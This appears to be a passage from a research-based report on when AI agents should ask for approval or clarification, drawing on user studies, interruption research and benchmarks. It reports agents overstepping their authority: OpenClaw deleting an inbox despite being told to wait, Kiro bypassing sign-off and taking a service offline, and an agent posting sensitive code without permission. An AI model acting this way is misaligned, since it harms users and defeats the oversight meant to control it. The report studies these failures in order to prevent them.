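Standing rules should reduce the number of prompts, because the user decides once instead of many times. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

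One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that overreached. A third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked about everything | Asked after automatic review | Wrote their own rules |
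|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

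It isn't clear why this group approved more. Its members saw prompts only for actions they had chosen to be asked about, so the approval rates aren't directly comparable, although this group's rate was higher for all seven actions. Perhaps people who had already set up rules felt protected by the system. The difference in blocking between this group and the automatic-review group was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

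Approving an action outside the task isn't always an error, since someone might be glad that the assistant suggested $12 of travel insurance. Approvals that contradict a person's own stated wishes are a better sign of trouble. Before the simulated day, participants said whether they would want the assistant to take particular actions. In the group with rules, 56 prompts were for actions that the same person had said the assistant should never take, and people approved 24 of them.

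Choosing "never" would often have worked better. All the actions that read private information were unnecessary, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without disrupting the tasks, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. The other categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions. For example, a rule against spending any money would have blocked the airport ride the user had asked for.

Narrower rules can avoid this problem. *Options, Not Clicks* describes a system that lets users limit a permission to certain resources, for example by allowing email only to addresses at one company. People granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this system as with the ordinary one. The shop's manager might allow the agent to email the shop's own staff and require approval for email to anyone else.

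In Yan's study, people who were shown every prompt blocked 60% of the overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The studies used different people and tasks, but Yan's participants also saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and 7 of those actions went beyond the request. Anthropic's testers had to find one bad command among many more good ones. This difference is a reason to think people can review actions usefully if the prompts are few and easy to understand.

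### A stop that existed only in the conversation

The user in the email deletion case described near the beginning was Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In February 2026, she asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which messages to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the agent began deleting her inbox anyway.

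The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Willison quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more. Her instruction was lost in the process.

This account comes from Yue herself, not from an investigation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the instructions to be proactive that she could find, but might have missed some. Whatever the exact cause, the agent would stop only if the instruction to do so stayed in its memory and the model followed it. The test inbox didn't reveal the problem because it was too small to fill the agent's memory.

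Anthropic explains that the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces permission rules. An instruction in the conversation affects what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the program allows. If a rule requires approval for deleting email, the program will still request approval after the model has lost every earlier instruction. An account that can read messages but not delete them would be safer still, since nobody could approve a deletion by mistake.

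An approval rule has to cover every route to the action. For instance, a rule about the agent's email tool won't stop a script that connects directly to the mail server. For the same reason, the shop's manager shouldn't rely on writing "don't email anyone until I've checked" in the request. The agent should have no working way to send the emails until the manager approves them.

### Making a few approvals count

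Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its own experiment found that people missed more than 86% of dangerous commands. A person may know things that an automatic reviewer can't find out, such as which customers are related. Someone who approves only a few actions also has time to examine each one.

The earlier formula for deciding whether a single check is worthwhile shows how much this could matter. The table shows how much harm, measured in working time, a bad action would have to cause to justify a prompt that takes 10 seconds to answer. The shares refused come from the two experiments, but the shares of bad actions are invented.

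| Which actions wait | Share that are bad | Share of bad ones refused | Harm that justifies a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, late in a session | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 56 hours |
| All of them, early in a session | 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 16 hours |
| Only high-stakes ones | 1 in 50 | 17% | 49 minutes |
| Only high-stakes ones, in plain language | 1 in 50 | 60% | 14 minutes |

Most of the improvement comes from asking about actions that are more likely to be bad. The last row depends on Yan's result carrying over to high-stakes work, which nobody has tested. The table also leaves out any extra attention people might give the remaining prompts once the harmless ones are removed.

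A designer can combine this kind of approval with automatic review. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that explicit "ask" and "deny" rules take effect before the automatic check. The shop's manager can therefore leave routine actions to auto mode and still require approval for the live merge and the emails.

People may not set rules about which actions need approval unless someone requires them to. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of that may reflect individual developers giving agents more autonomy in some kinds of work than in others. Even so, the researchers recommend that teams agree on which actions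 need approval instead of leaving it to personal habit.

The prompt must also show what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that current products often show a preview when an agent edits a file, but most of their prompts show only a command on a single line. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected previews of code changes were less likely to approve four risky kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review. That may only mean that careful people both inspect previews and review risky actions closely. The researchers list the effect of previews on approval decisions as a question for future studies.

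In the shop, the agent could divide the 300 pairs by how strong the evidence is. Suppose 280 pairs share an email address and a phone number, and 20 share only a name and postal address. The agent could ask for approval of the 280 in one prompt that gives the matching rule, a few examples and confirmation that a backup exists. The manager could then decide the 20 doubtful pairs individually. At ten seconds each, that would take about three minutes, compared with fifty minutes for all 300.

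The prompt for the emails should show the message, the number of recipients and how the agent chose them. The approval should apply only to that message and that list of recipients. If the agent changes either afterwards, the program should ask again.

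## Deciding whether to ask what the user wants or carry on

When a request leaves a point open, such as whether a mother and daughter with the same name and address count as duplicates, the agent can ask, guess, or leave that part of the job undone. Answering a question takes a little of the person's time, but a wrong guess may take much more.

### Horvitz's rule

The usual way to make this choice comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, who wanted to combine the two approaches in the debate between Shneiderman and Maes. Horvitz tried this in LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in the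 details.

Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. The designer puts a value on each outcome, such as acting when the user wants help and acting when they don't, and weights it by its probability. As the probability that the user wants help rises, the best choice changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting.

Suppose that a correct appointment saves the user 10 minutes, that an unwanted one costs 30 because other people have already received the invitation, and that a question costs 2. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected values in minutes are:

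- doing nothing: 0
- asking: 10p − 2
- acting: 10p − 30(1 − p)

LookOut should ask when p, the probability that the user wants the appointment, is between 20% and about 93%, and act without asking when p is higher. If an unwanted appointment wasted only 2 minutes, asking would never be the best choice, because the mistake would take no more time than the question. LookOut should then act whenever p is above 17%.

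### The threshold for an agent with a job to do

An agent that has received a request already knows that the user wants something, but it may be unsure which reading of the request is right. The user's answer lets it do the right work. If p is now the probability that the agent's best reading is right, and the other figures stay the same, guessing is worth 10p − 30(1 − p) minutes and asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8 minutes. The two are equal when p is 95%, so the agent should ask when p is lower. If wrong work wastes only 2 minutes, the threshold falls to 83%.

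In general, the agent should ask when:

**confidence < 1 − cost of the question ÷ (value of right work + cost of wrong work)**

The table gives the threshold for work worth 10 minutes.

| Cost of wrong work | Question costs 2 minutes | Question costs 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 83% | 58% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 99.4% | 98.4% |

In the shop, the rule for matching customers belongs in the bottom row. An agent would need to be almost certain of the rule before merging live records without asking. But it could reasonably guess how to sort the list of pairs, since re-sorting takes seconds.

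The time estimates don't have to be exact. If wrong work wastes 30 minutes, an agent that is 90% sure and guesses gains 6 minutes on average, instead of the 8 it would gain by asking. Overconfidence is a bigger problem. An agent that is 97% sure but right only 70% of the time loses 2 minutes on average by guessing, which is 10 minutes worse than asking. LookOut got its probability from a text classifier that Horvitz had trained on about 1,000 emails for this one decision. A general agent has to estimate how likely it is to have understood almost any request correctly, which is much harder.

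LookOut also let users set the two thresholds. This may work for agents too, since a person may find it easier to say "ask me if you're in any doubt about customers" than to put a number on how bad a mistake would be.

### When the answer doesn't help, or nobody is there

The 95% threshold applies when every answer tells the agent what the user wants. If only half of answers do, and the agent still has to guess after the others, the threshold drops to 90%. If only a quarter do, it drops to 80%.

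An answer can also be wrong. If the agent asks how to define a duplicate, the manager may reply "same name and address" without thinking of relatives who share both. At these costs, a question is worthwhile only if the answer is at least five percentage points more likely to be right than the agent's own guess. The agent is more likely to get a right answer if it asks something the manager knows. For example, it could show three doubtful pairs of records and ask which are the same person.

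Some questions aren't worth asking, because the answer wouldn't change the work. If two matching rules produce the same 300 pairs, the agent doesn't need to know which one the manager prefers. It can check whether the results are the same by running both rules on the data.

If the person is away, asking also delays the work. Suppose that each minute of delay does as much harm as losing six seconds of the person's time. If the person is at lunch for an hour, the delay adds the equivalent of 6 minutes to the 2 minutes the question takes, and the threshold falls from 95% to 80%. The delay does less harm if the agent has other useful work to do in the meantime. If no answer can come in time, the agent must either guess or leave the job undone. It should guess only if it is more than 75% sure when wrong work would waste 30 minutes, or more than 17% sure when wrong work would waste 2 minutes.

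An assistant that asks a question also needs a default in case nobody replies. LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then disappeared without acting. At level six of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer goes ahead unless the person objects in time. Going ahead after silence is reasonable for work on a copy of the shop's database, but not for the emails, because the manager may not have seen the question.

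### Between asking and guessing

When the user's goal is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If his scheduling assistant, LookOut, couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user pick. An agent also has several ways to do less when it is uncertain.

An agent can state its assumption and carry on. Suppose it is 90% sure, and the person reads the assumption early enough that correcting a mistake takes 5 minutes instead of 30. Carrying on is then worth 8.5 minutes on average, slightly more than the 8 from asking. But if the person sees the assumption in time in only half of cases, the figure falls to about 7.3, and asking is better. The agent therefore has to state the assumption somewhere the person will look, before building much on it.

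The agent can also start with the work that every reading of the request requires. In the shop, "those affected" might be all 300 customers whose records changed or only the 40 with a new login address. Either way, the agent has to merge the records, identify the 40 and draft their message, so it can do all of that before it needs an answer. If the manager were unreachable and the 40 were about to lose access to their accounts, emailing only them would be safer, because the shop can email the other 260 later but can't take back a message it has sent.

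A draft works well when people find it easier to recognise what they want than to describe it. A manager who asks for an email may have no view on how formal it should be until they see a draft. A draft takes longer to read than a short question, though, and people may accept a mediocre one to save effort.

Finally, the agent can ask its questions together. Suppose the user needs a minute and a half to turn to the agent and half a minute to answer each question. Four questions then take 8 minutes if asked separately and 3.5 minutes if asked together. This works only for questions the agent can foresee. If it saves all its questions until the end of a job, it has to guess the answers while it works.

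### Do agents notice what is missing?

Most coding benchmarks can't measure how well an agent decides when to ask, because they give it a complete description and score only whether the finished program works. *ClarEval* (2026) instead gives coding agents incomplete instructions and measures whether they bring up the missing technical requirements before writing code. It also penalises redundant questions, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

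It is harder to say what makes a question good. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which uses vague versions of real software issues, compares numerical representations of what the agent knew before and after the user's answers. This measures how much the agent learned, but not whether it needed the information. A question about the history of the shop's database might teach the agent a great deal, but it would be worthless by Horvitz's rule if the answer didn't affect any merges.

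Researchers are also trying to train models directly to judge when to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to teach models to ask better questions about software tasks, and one of its aims is to reduce the burden on the user. A model rewarded only for finished work would learn to ask whenever a question might help even slightly, so the training also has to penalize it for taking up the user's time.

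An experiment on web agents gives an idea of how much a good answer from the user could add. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (April 2026), Zou, Miao and colleagues used 165 tasks on realistic copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. In one version, they left an essential requirement out of the request and had a simulated user supply it when the agent was about 60% of the way through. The table compares these runs with runs in which the user never supplied it.

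| Model | Tasks solved without the requirement | Tasks solved when it arrived partway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 |

The best model's score rose from 13% to 55% when the simulated user supplied the missing requirements. These models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably solve more of the tasks with the same information. But even a more capable model can't work out a requirement that only the user knows. Clarifying questions would usually bring smaller gains than these, because the researchers chose requirements that changed the right answer, and the simulated user provided them without being asked. In ordinary use, an agent first has to notice that something is missing.

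### When the goal changes during the work

Sometimes a user makes a clear request and then changes their mind. Zou and colleagues also tested revisions, in which the user corrects a mistake in the request, and retractions, in which the user drops a requirement.

After a revision, success depended almost entirely on using the new information. Most models solved almost no tasks without it, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved more than half within about 15 actions of receiving it. Retractions had less effect on how many tasks the agents eventually solved, and mainly helped them finish sooner. For all three kinds of change, most of the recovery came within about ten actions, then the success rate levelled off. An agent that hasn't adapted by then probably won't, so that is a sensible point for a person to check on it again.

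When the researchers added a requirement late, each model failed only one to five of the tasks it had solved without the addition. The models took about the same number of actions but generated more text, which suggests that they used the extra text to replan.

The test leaves out the hardest part of a real change of mind, because none of its updates made earlier work wrong. Suppose the shop's agent has merged 150 of 300 pairs of accounts when the manager writes that wholesale customers have several accounts on purpose, one for each branch. If the agent applies the new rule only to the remaining pairs, the shop ends up with some wholesale accounts merged and others separate. The agent should stop, list the wholesale accounts it has already merged, and restore them before going on. If it can't restore them all, it should tell the manager before doing anything else.

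### Doing more than the person asked

An agent can also be clear about the goal and still do things the person never asked for. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, Amazon's agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug. It had inherited an engineer's elevated access, and it bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

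In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how readily agents exceed their authority, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases. Each task has a request, a test of whether the agent finished, and one or more actions that the request didn't authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. In one run, the agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix.

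The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so a test that scored only completion would have missed the problem. More reasoning effort made almost no difference.

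The 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday use, because the tasks came from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and the researchers deliberately left the unauthorised action available. They also counted only the unauthorised actions they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others. The tasks had a five-minute limit, and longer jobs may give agents more opportunities to overstep.

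*SNARE* (2026) reports a very similar figure for coding agents, 19.51% of harmless requests. The agreement means little because *SNARE* generates scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, but its examples are still instructive. In one, all four agents were asked only to move an old database to a new format, and they exposed the passwords for the live system, although the job didn't require it.

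In Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiment, agents could contact a simulated user at any time. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked a question before finishing and in 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the subject of the task. Agents asked in 31.8% of runs overall. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%.

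The questions may not have caused all of this association. Some tasks probably have more obvious boundaries, which could make an agent both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. Still, the simulated user refused any unauthorised action an agent proposed, so some of the questions must have had a chance to prevent one. Real people would refuse less often. In Yan's study, people who saw every prompt approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

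Asking also didn't make agents safe in general. In nearly a quarter of the runs in which an agent overstepped, it asked a question before the end. It may have asked about something else, or asked too late. An agent may not ask about everything important, though a manager who has answered two sensible questions about duplicates might easily assume it will.

Telling the agent its limits may help more than relying on it to ask. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code the same harmless requests with and without a statement of what it had permission to do. It overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. Removing the statement also raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on other combinations of agent and model.

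Qu and colleagues think this is a problem for testing, because a benchmark that spells out the boundary makes agents look better than they are. But it helps the person writing a request. The shop's manager can add "change only the customer records, and don't touch payment details" in a few seconds. That instruction doesn't replace an enforced permission rule, but it can prevent mistakes that no one thought to write a rule for.

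### Complaints about asking too little and too much

Users complain both about unnecessary questions and about agents that carry on when they should have asked. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases in which an agent handled a job in a way the user didn't expect. The search found 6,623 descriptions of such cases, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories, five of which concern when to ask or stop.

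| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Worked on things outside the task | 7.5% |
| Stopped before the task was done | 4.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have proceeded | 1.2% |

Complaints that agents failed to ask are three or four times as common as complaints that they asked needlessly, but nobody counted the tasks behind these complaints, so they don't show how often each problem occurs. People are more likely to write about a deleted folder than about a pointless question. If users posted about one in 100 consequential steps taken without permission, but only one in 1,000 needless questions, then needless questions would be about three times as common as those steps.

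Mittal and colleagues showed 73 frequent users of agents examples of particular failures and asked whether they had experienced them. How often people had experienced a failure bore almost no relation to how often it appeared in complaints on Reddit. Excessive flattery made up 1.3% of the complaints, about the same share as needless questions, yet 13 of the 16 people who saw an example of it had experienced it. When the researchers asked people to recall a failure unaided, nobody mentioned flattery.

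The survey does support a difference in how serious the errors are. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the seriousness of needless questions at 1.9, among the lowest scores. They rated taking consequential steps without permission among the more serious and harder-to-notice failures. This fits the threshold formula, in which avoiding a serious mistake justifies many small questions. But people were rating short written examples, so the 1.9 is weak evidence of how they would feel after thirty needless questions in their own work.

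### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should make these choices. OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new text tells GPT to seek clarification where needed or offer a safer alternative. If a request is ambiguous, GPT should cover every reading where possible. It should also check with users if it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, for example by pointing out that they may regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what they will conclude as "a decision the user has already made",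 so it can't quietly leave the email unsent or do extra work on the assumption that the user would approve.

Under the Spec, GPT should also use earlier conversations and stored memories as evidence of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could reduce the number of questions an agent asks. If the manager said last month that family members should keep separate accounts, the agent doesn't have to ask again. Mowshowitz notes that, under the Spec, GPT should not overgeneralise from such context or let it override the details of a request.

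The October revision of the Spec lowered the rank of its principle on controlling and communicating side effects, so that a user can explicitly override it. Even when a task looks like a test, GPT must treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to find the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. For example, if a user wants one bug fixed, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, the constitution suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. If Claude can't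 finish a task within its limits, it should report that rather than get around a safeguard.

The two documents differ more in style than in how an agent following them would act in the shop. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules, and says the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. Under either, the agent would raise the problem of the mother and daughter before deleting anything, but neither gives a number for how sure it must be. With phrases like "genuine ambiguity" and clarification "as needed", the model still has to weigh the same quantities as in Horvitz's formula, without information only the user has about how bad some outcomes would be. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little help with difficult cases.

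Published guidance doesn't guarantee how a model will behave, either. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". To test the agent, the shop's manager could put a few known families into a copy of the database, give the agent the usual request, and see whether it asks about them, states an assumption or merges them without saying so.

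## Choosing the moment to call the person back

An agent that stops to ask a question may interrupt someone who is busy with other work. The question disturbs them less just after they send an email than halfway through writing it. The agent often has some choice about when to ask, because few questions need an answer within seconds.

### What an interruption does to someone's work

Suppose the shop's manager is adding up a supplier's invoice when the agent asks whether two customers are the same person. After answering, the manager has to find their place in the invoice again. Psychologists use the term "resumption lag" for the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the old task.

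Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, measured how long people take to resume a task after an interruption. In their study, 96 students played a game about supplying simulated tanks. Thirty times in an hour, the computer replaced the game with a radar task lasting 30 to 45 seconds. When the game returned, the students took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their next move, twice the usual gap between moves.

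The two researchers had already proposed an explanation in *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002). In their account, people keep an intention, such as "add up line 12", in ordinary memory, and the most active intention directs what they do. Old intentions fade gradually and compete with newer ones. To switch tasks, a person has to spend a moment strengthening the new intention until it is the most active. To switch back, they need a reminder that was in view both when they left the task and when they returned.

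The students' results partly support the idea about reminders. A warning came before each interruption, and the game either stayed visible during the warning or disappeared. Students who could still see the game resumed faster than those who couldn't when the warning lasted eight seconds, but not when it lasted two or four. The gap appeared because longer warnings slowed the students with a blank screen and didn't make the others any quicker, so the result isn't good evidence for long warnings. *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) found that changing the visual reminders during an interruption made it harder to resume a puzzle. An agent's question should therefore leave the person's window, cursor and place on the page as they were.

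Even interruptions of a few seconds can cause errors. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat seven steps in the order spelled out by the word UNRAVEL. At U, they reported whether a character was underlined or in italics. About every six steps, they were interrupted and had to type a few characters before continuing where they had left off. On the first step after an interruption, students did the wrong step twice as often as usual if the interruptions averaged 2.8 seconds, and three times as often if they averaged 4.4 seconds. They were no worse at carrying out the steps themselves.

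An approval prompt that takes ten seconds to answer lasts longer than either of these interruptions. If the results also apply to approval prompts, the main risk is that the manager skips or repeats part of their own work, such as paying the invoice without checking the total.

Longer interruptions may do more harm, but the evidence is mixed. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested interruptions of up to a minute and found that people resumed more slowly after longer and more demanding ones. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* reports only a slight trend in the same direction, which could be due to chance. Reviewing 300 pairs of customer records would take far longer than a minute.

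### During a task or between tasks

In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) tested how much the timing of an interruption matters. They gave 50 people a series of tasks, such as adding four numbers or filling in a form, that each took about half a minute. They interrupted half the participants during tasks and the other half between tasks. Each interruption took around 20 seconds and involved choosing a headline for a news story or deciding whether to trade some shares.

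| | Interrupted during tasks | Interrupted between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per task | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Annoyance, from 1 to 25 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Rise in anxiety over the session, on a scale from 20 to 80 | 11.7 | 6.3 |

The effect on speed was smaller. People in the first group took an average of 32 to 34 seconds when interrupted during a task and 29 seconds when not interrupted. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall speed.

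The first group made about as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people were reserving some attention for the next interruption. If so, an agent that might ask something at any moment could make a person's work worse even when it asks nothing.

People also completed the interrupting tasks about 15% faster when they were in the middle of something else, although this difference could be due to chance. The researchers think people were eager to return to what they had been doing, which would be a bad state of mind for approving a deletion.

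These results favour waiting for a task boundary, a natural pause between one piece of the person's work and the next. How long to wait depends on how the delay affects the agent's job. In an earlier example, each minute of delay counted as six seconds of the person's time. At that rate, saving three or four seconds would justify a wait of only 30 to 45 seconds. Avoiding errors and annoyance would justify a longer wait.

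Software also has to recognise a boundary. In *Paying Attention to Interruption*, Bailey describes later work that uses the structure of a person's task to find less disruptive moments. Some signs are easy to detect, such as the person sending an email or closing a file, but software gets no such signal when they finish a train of thought.

### When the person expects the call

The participants in these experiments had no reason to care about the news stories or the radar task. The shop's manager, by contrast, asked for the database job and wants it finished, which may make it easier to switch to the agent's question. But Bailey and Konstan cite earlier research suggesting that an interruption does more harm when it resembles the task it interrupts, so a manager who is answering one customer's complaint may find a question about two other customers especially confusing.

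The experiments also required people to respond at once, while the manager can usually finish a sentence before responding. Altmann and Trafton note that interruptions tend to be more disruptive when the system controls the timing.

People who set their own pace can sometimes make up the time they lose to an interruption. Bailey and Konstan describe a study by Zijlstra and colleagues in which interruptions made people edit documents faster but also raised their anxiety. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) cites a 2008 study by Mark and colleagues as evidence that interruptions cause stress. A company that measures only completion times could therefore miss much of the harm.

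An agent's job also changes while the person is away. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* notes that theories of interruption come mainly from tasks that don't change during the interruption. In its experiment with a changing task, people with better working memory resumed more accurately but no faster, which only partly fits the memory account. A manager who returns to the agent after an hour can't rely on remembering where the job was.

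The seconds measured in laboratories are therefore a poor guide to how an agent's call affects a working day. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) studied how people suspended and resumed tasks during ordinary work, using a program that logged their open windows and incoming alerts. A company could measure the effect of an agent's calls itself by keeping the same kind of log and including questions from agents.

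### Four ways to arrange a call

The researcher Daniel McFarlane distinguished four ways to coordinate an interruption. Each has a counterpart for agents.

| Method | What the agent does | Where it fits in the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Shows a prompt or sounds an alert at once | The agent has found that it is damaging live records | It may come at the worst moment |
| Negotiated | Shows that a question is waiting and lets the manager choose when to open it | Whether a mother and daughter are one customer | The manager may put it off for too long |
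| Mediated | Lets software pick the moment from the manager's activity or calendar | A question that can wait a few minutes | The software may misjudge what the manager is doing |
| Scheduled | Saves questions for an agreed time, such as a daily digest | Preferences about the layout of reports | Work that depends on the answers has to wait |

The negotiated method is a sensible default for most questions, because the person has more information about their own work than the software does. It needs a fallback for questions that become urgent. An agent could queue a question and send an alert only when it runs out of other work or a deadline is near.

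Removing alerts altogether may force people to put more effort into staying informed. For this reason, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) studied what happened in a workplace when people's email alerts were turned off. Someone who doesn't trust an agent to alert them when something goes wrong may keep opening its window to check. A daily digest works only if the person is confident that the agent will report urgent matters sooner.

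### Assistants that offer help unasked

Two studies of programming assistants tested mediated timing, in which the software chooses when to interrupt. They show when people welcome an interruption, although in both studies the person did the work and the assistant offered help, which is the reverse of supervising an agent.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 computer science students wrote small programs with three versions of an assistant based on GPT-4. One version mostly waited for a request. The other two also sent messages or edited the code unprompted, for example when the student ran the program, pasted several lines or did nothing for 30 seconds.

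Those two versions stepped in 398 times. Students used 53% of these interventions and ignored or didn't notice 35%. They found the remaining 12% disruptive, meaning they turned to the assistant, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed what it had done.

Interrupting at task boundaries mostly worked well. Students took up 73% of the interventions that followed a large paste and 67% of those that followed running the program, but they ignored about half of those that came when they finished a block of code. Many of these only acknowledged the work and offered more help, which isn't useful even at a good moment.

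Inactivity was a bad signal because many students who stopped typing were thinking hard about a problem. The designers had expected them to have attention to spare. The same action could also mean different things from different students. Some wrote comments as instructions for the assistant, while others wrote them as notes to themselves.

Disruptions also varied with the stage of the work. Debugging accounted for about 26% of all exchanges with the assistant but only 7% of disruptions. Writing new code accounted for the largest share of disruptions, 33%, but also for 38% of exchanges, so it was not disproportionately disruptive. The exchanges include ones that the students started, so the comparison is rough.

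Students spent about 19 seconds taking in each response from the assistants that stepped in, compared with 35 seconds for the one that waited, but they didn't finish the tasks any sooner. They also found the help more disruptive, rating disruption on a seven-point scale at 4.6 for the basic version that stepped in and 1.6 for the assistant that waited. A version with a visible cursor showing what the assistant was doing scored 3.8, but the difference from the basic version could be due to chance.

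A larger experiment, reported in *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), found a clearer benefit. In it, 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions. Different groups used different versions of the suggesting assistant.

| Suggesting assistant | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
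|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| Standard, with a preview of the changes | 12% | 80% |
| More frequent, with more suggestions each time | 12% | 47% |

The more frequent version waited five seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and offered five at a time instead of three. Students opened more of its suggestions (9.5 per task against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1). These differences in use were not statistically significant, but the difference in preference was. An assistant can help people get more done and still annoy them so much that they would rather not have it.

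The ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the student's code, so some of the gain may have come from better information rather than unprompted help. The frequent version differed from the standard one in several ways, so it is hard to say how much of the dislike was due to timing.

Most students liked Chen and colleagues' standard assistant, even though it made suggestions after only five seconds of inactivity, while students in Pu and colleagues' study disliked help after 30 seconds. This is probably because Chen and colleagues' suggestions appeared as one-line summaries in a side panel, which students could open or ignore, whereas Pu and colleagues' assistant could also change the code the student was working on. An agent that can't judge the right moment to ask a question can still make the question easy to put off.

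### Predicting when a user will step in

An agent could instead learn when people tend to take over. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks with a web agent, such as finding a flight within a budget. People stepped in to correct errors, to get past pages the agent couldn't handle, and to add preferences they had left out. Some, for example, thought to name a brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one.

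The researchers then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the person would intervene, and tested the models on 251 steps. The published scores can be used to calculate how many interventions each model correctly predicted and how many times it would have stopped when the person did not intervene.

| Method | Interventions caught, out of 37 | False alarms | Timing score |
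|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
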